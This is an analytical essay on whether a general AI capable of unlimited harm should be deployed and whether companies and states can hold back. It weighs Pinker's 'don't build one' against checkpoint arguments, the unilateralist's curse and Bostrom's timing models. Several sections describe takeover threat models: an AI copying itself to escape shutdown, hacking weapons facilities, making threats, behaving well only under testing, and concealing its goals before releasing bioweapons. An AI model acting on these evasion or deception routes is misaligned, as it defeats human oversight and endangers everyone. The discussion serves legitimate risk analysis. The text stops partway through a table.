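# Whether a General AI That Could Do Unlimited Harm Should Ever Be Deployed, and Whether Institutions Can Refrain

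## The question and the terms it needs

People have worried about uncontrollable machines for almost as long as computers have existed. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine able to learn and make decisions would not be obliged to decide as its makers would have liked. Today people worry about accidents with artificial intelligence (AI), deliberate misuse of it, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some of these people think human extinction is a real possibility. Others find this far-fetched, and a popular reply among them is that nobody has to build such a machine.

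The best-known version comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay on Wiener's legacy, he granted that anybody can imagine a "Doomsday Computer", a machine that has evil aims and power over everything, never switches off, and can't be tampered with. His advice was "Don't build one." He had made the same point a year earlier in his book *Enlightenment Now*, and he hasn't softened much since. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander, a blogger, takes them seriously, and Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that he puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

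Pinker's advice, "Don't build one," treats two questions as one. The first is whether it could ever be right to deploy an AI system with no upper limit on the harm it might cause. The second is whether the people able to deploy such a system can be trusted to hold back. Someone can agree entirely with Pinker on the ethics and still expect the system to be built, because the advice works only if everyone able to build one follows it indefinitely.

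Pinker himself signed a similar complaint, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which went online on November 18, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories charge that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". One can consistently doubt the catastrophe and distrust the company, but it is hard to sign that sentence and also treat "don't build one" as settling the question.

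### Systems, roles and uses

A *general AI* is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A system that could write the chess program, argue a case in court and design a drug, each at least as well as a competent professional, would probably qualify. A *superintelligence* is an intellect far better than people at practically everything.

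Some critics think these ideas are fundamentally confused. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 excerpt from his book in Popular Science, Pinker called the concept of general AI "barely coherent" because he sees intelligence as a collection of special-purpose gadgets rather than a single substance that a mind can have more or less of. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that OpenAI's recent GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than the much older GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He says his argument requires no further philosophical claim. Defining general AI by the work it can do avoids most of this dispute, because one can test whether a system does the work without settling what intelligence is.

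A system has *unlimited destructive scope* if the harm it could do through failure or misuse has no upper bound short of human extinction. In one example that Pinker discusses, an AI told to keep the water level steady behind a dam floods a town because its instructions didn't include protecting the town. That would be horrible, but the flood would be confined to the valley. Even the 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller would have had limited scope. Matthijs Maas, who writes on AI governance, describes it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a "continent destroyer", some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. An AI that could design new pathogens, get them made and carry on after people tried to stop it might have no such limit.

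The term describes the most harm a system could do, so a system could have unlimited scope and a very small chance of ever doing harm. Saying that a system has unlimited scope is also a strong claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are strict about what it takes to support it. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so evidence that an AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war is not evidence that it could kill everyone. Anyone who claims it could kill everyone has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki also count two outcomes besides extinction as permanent catastrophes. In one, civilization collapses and can never recover. In the other, people survive, and perhaps even prosper, but permanently lose any real say over where civilization goes.

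*Deployment* means putting a trained system to real use, whether or not the public has access. In a public release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a paid connection that the company can switch off. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after which nobody can withdraw the model. With limited access, the developer chooses its customers, such as a few dozen firms that defend computer networks. With internal use, the developer keeps the model to itself and uses it for its own coding or AI research.

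Internal use is easy to overlook because a company may not announce it. It also weakens a common reassurance, that AI will be adopted slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products and from people's decisions to adopt those products, and they expect the big effects on society to take decades. That may well be right for the economy at large, but slow adoption gives less protection when a company uses its own model to help write the next one, because it has no product to launch and no customer to persuade.

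A *high-stakes role* is one in which a single wrong action could cause mass death or damage that nobody can undo. Advising a president on whether incoming missiles are real is a high-stakes role, while drafting the president's birthday cards is not. The same model could do both, so a safety test of the model alone can't settle whether a deployment is acceptable.

A *dual-use technology* has both peaceful and destructive uses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system for finding medicines. In 2022 researchers showed how easily they could make it generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Most of what a general AI did would be dual-use. This is a large part of why not building one would be a sacrifice, since avoiding the destructive uses may also mean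 giving up beneficial ones such as finding medicines.

### Ability and access

How much harm a system could do depends on its abilities and its access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls this access "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities for acting on the world that are available to a system, such as an internet connection, permission to run code, or the power to instruct other AI systems. A system's abilities set the maximum harm it could do, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that maximum. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with full access to a laboratory that makes DNA to order. When a job requires some access, the people in charge can still narrow the permissions that come with it.

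Sienicki and Sienicki add further conditions, including autonomy, which is how far a system acts without waiting for a person. They warn against treating these conditions as a checklist. Someone who wants to cause harm can do a great deal of it with an AI that has hardly any autonomy, because the person supplies the autonomy.

People disagree about how far an AI's ability would bring it access, and Pinker thinks it hardly would. Without human cooperation, he wrote, even an AI that wanted power would be an "impotent brain in a vat". It would need chips, electricity and robots, and people would have to supply them. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a brilliant new chip but still needs someone to manufacture it, in a plant that uses enormous amounts of energy and materials from around the world.

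Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underrates what the word "superintelligence" means. A system that was better than people at nearly everything would also be better at making money on the markets and at persuasion, and it could use both to get things nobody had meant to give it. This argument rests on the definition of superintelligence, so it carries weight if such a system ever exists, but less for systems that are only somewhat better than people, or better at only some things.

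A capable AI can also gain access without any cunning, because it is worth more when it is connected to other systems. A company that wants an AI to repair its software has to let it read the software and run code, and the better the AI gets, the more the company gains by letting it do more. Pinker is right that people would have to cooperate in giving an AI access, but they may have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

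### Holding back

*Restraint* is a decision not to build, spread or use a technology, made by someone who could. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was invented in 1733, but they weren't showing restraint, because apparently nobody had thought of it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did show restraint when they abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Maas, who supplies both examples, uses the word for withholding a technology indefinitely. It makes sense to include temporary pauses too, since scientists or companies have often been willing to offer only a pause.

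A state or company can hold back from building a technology, spreading it or using it, and the historical cases differ in where the restraint occurred. Restraint in building means never completing the technology. Teller's giant bomb was never built, and by Maas's count states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Restraint in spreading means keeping the technology from others, as when a government refuses to export bomb-making equipment or an AI company doesn't publish a model's weights. Restraint in using means having a weapon but not firing it, as with the nuclear arsenals since 1945.

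These forms of restraint don't protect people equally well. Nobody can steal a weapon that doesn't exist or launch it in a panic. Once a missile is in its silo, people have to decide repeatedly not to launch it, and each new government inherits that choice. A single lapse may be enough for a weapon to spread, especially if it is software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

A company can refrain from building a general AI, or it can build one and then refrain from deploying or using it. The second option looks hard to maintain. Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and once it is running, they will be tempted to let it help with their work. Swoboda and colleagues raise the more basic concern that a superintelligence might find a way around any stopping point that comes after it exists.

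Most parties find it easier to hold back when they expect their rivals to do the same, and that expectation requires promises and some way of checking them. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept even when breaking it becomes tempting. Suppose an AI company promises to stop training if its model ever becomes able to help somebody make a pathogen. Until the model can do this, the company gives up nothing by making the promise, so outsiders learn little from it. They would have more reason to believe the promise if the company had given an independent body the legal power to halt the work.

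*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For example, inspectors might visit a missile base and count the missiles. Inspectors have less to count under an agreement on AI, because a data center training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers from the outside. Maas lists the difficulty of monitoring and enforcement among the reasons many people expect no coordinated ban on advanced AI.

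### AI in December 2026

When Pinker first gave his advice in 2018, he added that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build a general AI. That is no longer true. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. Alexander mentions one at OpenAI that recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Whether the best of these systems already count as general AI depends on how strictly one reads "most kinds of intellectual work".

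### Which cases can help

There are more historical examples of restraint than people tend to remember. Maas lists dozens, from nuclear-powered aircraft to an early Soviet version of the internet. According to Maas, they are unfamiliar because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than technologies that nobody built. Anyone who chooses examples from memory will therefore choose too many failures of restraint.

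A long list has the opposite fault of including some projects that governments dropped because they cost too much or because officials were fighting each other. Such cases reveal little about whether people will give up something dangerous that they badly want. A useful case must therefore meet three conditions. The technology must have threatened deaths on a large scale, or informed people at the time must have thought it did. Somebody must have been able to go ahead with it. And danger must have been among the reasons for holding back, or at least among the stated reasons.

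Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons pass this test, and so do life scientists' pauses on some of their own experiments. The newer cases involve AI: its use in weapons and nuclear command, the models that companies held back, Anthropic's promise to pause, and the current proposals for agreed limits. These have a short record but involve the technology in question, so nobody has to argue by analogy. It also helps that the cases include failures as well as successes, and scientists and companies as well as states, since a treaty between governments may work quite differently from a company's promise to itself.

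Any selection will leave some distortion. The record can't include the worst possible failure, because no one would be left to study it. AI also lacks several features that, in Maas's view, made past technologies easier to give up. Some of those technologies needed years of work, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and the public disliked others. Companies earn money from AI long before it becomes general, and rivals in more than one country are building it.

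## The proposal that people would simply not deploy such a system

Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer concludes a longer argument, which is stronger than the advice alone. In his 2019 essay, he called the usual disaster stories "self-refuting" because the engineers in them are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it "control of the universe without testing how it works". The AI in these stories is just as inconsistent. It can work out how to rewire human brains, but it misunderstands a simple request so badly that it wrecks the world.

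### Reasons to expect restraint

Engineers test what they build, and Pinker cites accident statistics as evidence that this works. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. He expects the same practices to govern AI. He also doubts that an intelligent machine would want to take over, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People crave dominance because they evolved in competition with each other, and a machine has no such history.

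Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, suggested that people would turn off a dangerous AI. At a 2016 conference in Stockholm, someone asked him about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI could end humanity. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he asked whether people wouldn't "notice this, and start turning off the computers". He described the AI fleeing from machine to machine while people raced to shut down the last one, and said that this was a movie. But he said only that the world didn't "currently" support such scenarios, which left open whether it might later.

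The most careful version of the argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), by four AI researchers, one of them at Google. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and ask what else would have to happen before it could kill everyone. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They don't think AI can currently do any of these, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centers to build. Before an AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, the laying of internet cables, and the supply chains connecting them. They argue that this would take a long time, because robots improve much more slowly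 than software, and that each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds evidence about how organizations behave. It describes about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime. Most of these still run on decades-old statistical techniques. Organizations avoid more powerful methods because it is hard to predict how a complicated model will behave outside tests. Regulators slow adoption further. Losing a game harms no one, so the game-playing program AlphaZero could learn in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradually widening trials.

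They have kept this view despite the recent progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to set the pace. They also answer the worry that a company could bypass this constraint by using AI privately to do its own AI research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This finding is from 2026 and may not hold for long, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

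I find the adoption evidence the most convincing part of the case, because it shows what people did when mistakes had serious consequences. But it also undercuts Pinker's confidence in testing, since competent developers tested their products and still missed serious faults. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on doctors having already begun treatment. The makers of an early Bing chatbot apparently never considered that users might talk to it for more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in long conversations.

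Pinker's accident statistics are also limited because people can learn from an accident only if someone survives it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have helped send share prices plunging, the authorities introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Society could correct that mistake after it happened, but an AI with unlimited destructive scope might not allow a second attempt.

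Even Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on universal restraint. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want societies to become resilient enough to cope.

### Five places to stop

Swoboda and colleagues have turned the proposal into a formal argument. Its opening premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints, of which they list five:

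1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence at all.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function.
3. They decide whether to develop a fully automated economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare.
5. They can shut it down if it starts to pose a threat.

The remaining premise is that people have an opportunity to intervene at any checkpoint they reach. It follows that they can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

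Much of the argument's appeal comes from the number of checkpoints. If people had an even chance of stopping a dangerous AI at each of the five, and those chances were independent, the AI would get past all of them about 3 percent of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent. People who wrongly believed a system was safe when they built it would probably still believe so when they connected it to a power grid, so one mistake could lead them to let it past several checkpoints.

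The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it is only about what people are able to do. A pack-a-day smoker has twenty opportunities to quit each day and may take none of them. Pinker and Schmidt need the further claim that people will use their opportunities, and that depends on what those people know and want at the time.

### Once the system exists

Of the five checkpoints, Swoboda and colleagues place only the decision to build before superintelligence arrives. They have little confidence in the other four, for the same reason they reject Pinker's picture of a brain in a vat. A superintelligence could impersonate people with improved deepfakes to get the resources it wanted. It could break into weapons facilities through software flaws nobody else had found. It could also prepare for a shutdown by storing copies of itself in many places or making threats.

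These replies also rest on the definition of superintelligence, so they assume a great deal. For any obstacle, one can say that the system would find a way around it, and no experiment available today could show otherwise. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* gives one ground for doubt. Some complex systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no shortcut can predict them accurately. Markets and societies also react to whoever is trying to steer them, so a superintelligence with a grand plan for civilization would face much of the same uncertainty as a human planner. I think this is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI foresees every human move years ahead. It is a much weaker reason to feel safe from hacking, because an AI could exploit a security flaw without predicting how an economy will behave.

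Swoboda and colleagues also assume that the system would resist being switched off, based on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI told to make paper clips can't make them if it is off, and it can make more with more resources. This partly answers Pinker, since the AI could resist without any lust for power, just to finish its task. (In his open letter to Alexander, Pinker listed the paper-clip machine that consumes human bodies first among his preposterous scenarios.) But the idea applies to systems that pursue a goal persistently, over long periods and against opposition. Developers might build such systems, or they might build ones that do a task and stop.

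Even a brilliant AI would have trouble hiding, because a very large model needs racks of specialized chips and someone pays for their electricity. If only a few thousand buildings in the world could run the model, Schmidt's race to the last computer would be shorter than the movie version.

One objection to the off switch does not assume superintelligence. An AI might become so deeply embedded in power grids, finance and communications that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. The managers of a hospital that had come to depend on such a system would hesitate to unplug it on a suspicion, even if the system was not very intelligent. Switching it off would cause little disruption in the first week, but more with each year of use. I think this is the best and least exotic argument that Swoboda and colleagues have against the later checkpoints.

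Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would try to preserve humans because it would see that it needs them, much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen. This offers some reassurance about extinction but not much about losing control, since farmers also depend on cattle and keep many of them alive without giving them any say in how the farm is run. The reassurance might also be temporary, because Richards and colleagues say that AI depends on people "for now".

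I think Swoboda and colleagues are too hard on the checkpoint argument in one respect, because several of the checkpoints they place after superintelligence could come before it. Governments can decide now to keep AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which Richards and colleagues expect almost everyone to support. Much of an automated economy could also develop around weaker systems, while people still had more power than the AI. But people may not recognize these early checkpoints. A company that automates a warehouse is thinking about its wage bill and is unlikely to consider what automation could mean for humanity's future.

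Schmidt has become noticeably more concerned about being able to switch AI off. In 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AI posed an existential risk, although Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more worried about malicious people than about superintelligence. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports an interview in which he said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". When the interviewer asked whether such a system could resist, Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug". According to Futurism, he also said that humans wouldn't be able to police AI and that other AI systems might have to do it.

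In a talk quoted in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schmidt still says of computers that start improving themselves, "We're going to unplug them all." In 2016 he took it for granted that people would notice and act, but by 2024 he was saying that somebody had better be standing by and that technologists alone shouldn't make the decision.

### Before the system exists

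The decision to build looks like the best place to stop, and Swoboda and colleagues agree that it is more promising than the others. They argue that stopping there works only if people can recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent anyone from building it.

Pinker's Doomsday Computer is easy to recognize because he stipulates that it is malevolent and tamperproof. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that somebody might create such a system inadvertently. Swoboda and colleagues explain how that could happen. Large models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict. Developers understand little about how their models work inside, and the tools for examining them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Progress can also come in jumps. If a dangerous model arrived, experts might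 well disagree about whether it was dangerous.

Pinker's forecasting record, at least as Alexander tells it, shows how hard it is to predict what the next model will be able to do. In 2022, critics of AI pointed out that the leading models failed at very simple sums. If a prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, a model couldn't reliably give the total. Alexander predicted that bigger models would fix such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, released the following year, had no trouble with the trophy question. Plenty of clever people made similar mistakes, which worries me. If able observers can be this wrong about the next model, I wouldn't count on them to stop just before the dangerous one.

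Because people may not know which systems are dangerous, they could stop well short of any that might be. They would then have less trouble recognizing when to stop, but more trouble getting everyone to cooperate. The earlier they stop, the more useful and harmless work everyone has to give up, and the easier it is for a company to argue that its next model is far from dangerous.

Swoboda and colleagues cite, as evidence about cooperation, the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. None of the leading AI companies joined, and they went on to build more powerful systems. The argument is that if these companies wouldn't pause when there was still little money in AI, nobody should expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest.

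I think the episode shows only that asking companies to pause isn't enough, even for six months. A company that sincerely thought its 2023 models were harmless had no strong reason to pause, and it might act differently after a frightening accident.

### Why somebody might deploy it anyway

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how people who are neither malicious nor foolish could deploy a dangerous system. He considers highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation, but whose goals have gone wrong in a way that would lead them to seek power. People might deploy such a system because they mistakenly think it is safe, or because they have weighed the risk and decided to take it.

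People would be tempted to deploy a dangerous AI because it would be useful. Its makers would never release an AI that attacked them immediately. The worrying kind would do excellent work in nearly every situation and go wrong only in some that it had not yet encountered. Many people would buy such a system, even though nobody would buy Pinker's Doomsday Computer.

Competition adds pressure to deploy. A company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear what a rival state will do with the lead. Each can also tell itself that if it steps aside, somebody less careful will take its place. Careful testing takes time, so a race leaves less time for the safety habits Pinker relies on. He seems to accept that such races can happen, given the statement against Anthropic that he signed in November 2026.

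Competition also weakens an inference by Richards and colleagues, who suggest that most AI researchers must regard extinction as a remote prospect, and expect to see it coming, because they haven't stopped doing AI research. That may be true of most of them, but a frightened researcher might stay anyway, believing that quitting would change nothing.

The company that deploys an AI collects the profits, while the possible harm falls on everyone. This imbalance remains even if the harm is extinction, which would kill the chief executive too. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her new system will kill everybody. With eight billion people in the world, that comes to eight million deaths on average. Her own risk of dying is one in a thousand, and people have accepted worse odds for much smaller rewards.

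An AI that knew it was being tested could deceive even a cautious developer by behaving well until people trusted it. The best-known story of this kind is "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped write and that Pinker quotes at length to ridicule. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved *alignment*, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. It then brings them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. I have some sympathy with the ridicule, since the plot needs an AI that patiently conceals its goals for years. But a system that merely behaved differently when it detected a test would still be a problem, because its makers could test it for months and learn little about how it would behave outside tests.

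Carlsmith still thought disaster was unlikely. He multiplied his probability estimates for a chain of six conditions to get about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, though he later raised this to more than 10 percent. He also thought that even if misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, people would more likely than not prevent a permanent loss of control. So one can accept his whole account of why people would deploy a dangerous system and still agree with the defenders of checkpoints that they would probably avoid catastrophe.

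### The unilateralist's curse

Carlsmith also points to the number of actors. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine have accidentally created a form of the virus that spreads through the air, and each of them can decide to publish the discovery. Each scientist judges whether publishing would do more good than harm, and everyone's judgment is a little off. If even one of them is too optimistic and publishes, the discovery becomes public, even if the group's judgment is right on average.

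Suppose that each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of going ahead, and that they decide independently. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 10 actors independently has a 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With 20 actors, it is about 64 percent. To keep the total risk for 10 actors to 5 percent, each actor's chance would have to be about half a percent.

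The same calculation applies to decisions repeated over time. A company that declines to deploy a system this spring will face the question again with a better system in the fall. Five companies that each make eight such decisions make 40 in all. If each decision has only a 1 percent chance of being bad, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one bad decision is about a third.

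Independence is a strong assumption, however, because AI companies hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and may rely on the same safety tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, either all 10 would deploy the system or none would, and the chance of a deployment would stay at 5 percent however many companies there were.

A less extreme case may be closer to the truth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a test used by all 10 companies is misleading. If it is, each company has a 50 percent chance of deploying, and if it isn't, none of them deploys. Each company's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one deploys falls from about 40 percent to about 10 percent. However, if the test is misleading, an average of five companies deploy at once. That may leave few careful companies to raise the alarm, and those companies will have passed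 the same misleading test.

Competition links companies' decisions differently from correlated errors of judgment, which can make a first deployment less likely. Once one company deploys, the others have less to gain by waiting, so they become more likely to deploy too.

Pinker could fairly answer that 5 percent is far too high for anything that resembles a Doomsday Computer. If each of 20 actors had a one in ten thousand chance of deploying it, the chance that at least one would do so is only about 0.2 percent. I think he would be right if everyone could see that the machine was a Doomsday Computer. Five percent is more plausible for a profitable system whose dangers are in dispute, so the risk depends heavily on whether people recognize the danger. The number of actors also matters. At present only a few companies can train the most capable models, but once a developer publishes a model's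 weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would be less willing to act alone. They might discuss the decision with the others first, or defer to the group's judgment. Someone who is about to act could at least ask why nobody else has. One drawback is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. Another is that the principle doesn't restrain an actor who doesn't care what the others think.

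### An agent with an ordinary job

The discussion so far concerns people who decide, rightly or wrongly, to deploy something that might be dangerous. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that nobody had given a destructive role breached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the government didn't learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

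Korman (2026, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*) takes the breach as proof that the real danger from AI is "a mundane one", and thinks AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. He has a point, since an intrusion into a health portal is far from human extinction, and better computer security would help against such intrusions whatever one believes about superintelligence.

But the mundane case is a problem for the checkpoint argument too. The agent was already in ordinary use, and no official ever had to decide whether an AI should be allowed to break into a health system, so none had the chance to refuse. When the agent did cause harm, the government responsible for the portal took about three months to find out, which is a long delay for a plan that relies on people noticing harm and starting to turn off the computers.

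## Whether deployment could ever be justified

Even if some people would deploy a dangerous general AI, it still matters whether they would be right to do so. A system that could kill everyone might also cure most diseases, so refusing to deploy it would have victims too. Some people think nobody should ever build one, or at least not for a very long time. Others would wait until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to have it. The leading AI companies would deploy a system once it met a safety standard, and a few thinkers want to hurry because people will die during any delay.

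### Never, or not yet

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for giving up dangerous technologies in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which, as Dixon explains in *Manifest Technology*, could mean voluntarily giving up scientific research in these fields as well as the technology. That would go further than Pinker's "Don't build one," because scientists would stop before anybody knew how to build one.

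Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. If he was right, conscientious scientists who gave up the work would leave it to everyone else. But even if people will inevitably develop these technologies, it doesn't follow that they should.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they called for a global ban on advanced AI that would cover the computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. But according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, even they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped the world prepare.

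The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including religious leaders, five Nobel laureates, and political figures from the left and the right.

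The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. Public support looked distant at the time. A reader commenting on a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), cited a poll in which 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

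### Once it passes a test

AI companies generally propose to build a system, test it for dangerous abilities and deploy it only with adequate safeguards. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes an early version of OpenAI's rules, which rated each model from low to critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. The worst of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model. Engineers treat other products in much the same way, because no useful product is perfectly safe.

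Bostrom thinks a rule of this kind might be better than a ban in theory, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough criteria. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher. He argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in real use. A model might also deceive its testers, so the results are trustworthy only if the model is already honest, which is part of what the tests were supposed to establish.

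A standard for each release also fails to limit the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that a company could wrongly treat this as an allowance for every new model. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit would have to cover all companies' releases together, and no company can enforce that by itself.

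### Soon, because people die in the meantime

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues for developing superintelligence quickly, although his earlier work helped persuade many people that extinction would be uniquely terrible. The paper considers only people now alive. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

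His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If rejuvenation medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

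This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure applies only if the alternative is to do without superintelligence forever, so it is not the risk that Bostrom thinks people should take. When people can wait while researchers make the system safer, waiting is often the best choice in his models.

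Bostrom argues that the best time to wait is after the system exists but before its makers fully deploy it. Before it exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" of fast progress lasting weeks or months, then slower progress. He sums up the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

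Bostrom's position directly conflicts with the Statement on Superintelligence, because he wants researchers to learn from a system that the signatories would forbid anyone to build. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when to pause, gives reasons for and against a later pause. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn late has less time to go out of date. But until the pause, people face the earlier dangers without that knowledge.

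A late pause also requires great self-control from a company that has just built an extremely valuable machine. Bostrom says that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that the current lead is a few months. If his preferred pause lasted two years, competitors would probably catch up long before it ended.

### What a year's delay costs

The case for speed is clearest over a single year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, in a world of about 8.2 billion people. Suppose a system would end all deaths as soon as it was launched, and that waiting one year would make it perfectly safe. Launching now would save 63 million people but risk everybody. If only people now alive count, the two choices cost the same number of lives on average when the chance of killing everyone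 is

63 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.77 percent.

That is about 1 in 130. (With a rounder 60 million deaths, it is 0.7 percent.) Below this break-even point, launching now saves more lives on average, and above it, waiting does. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77%, or 1 in 130 |
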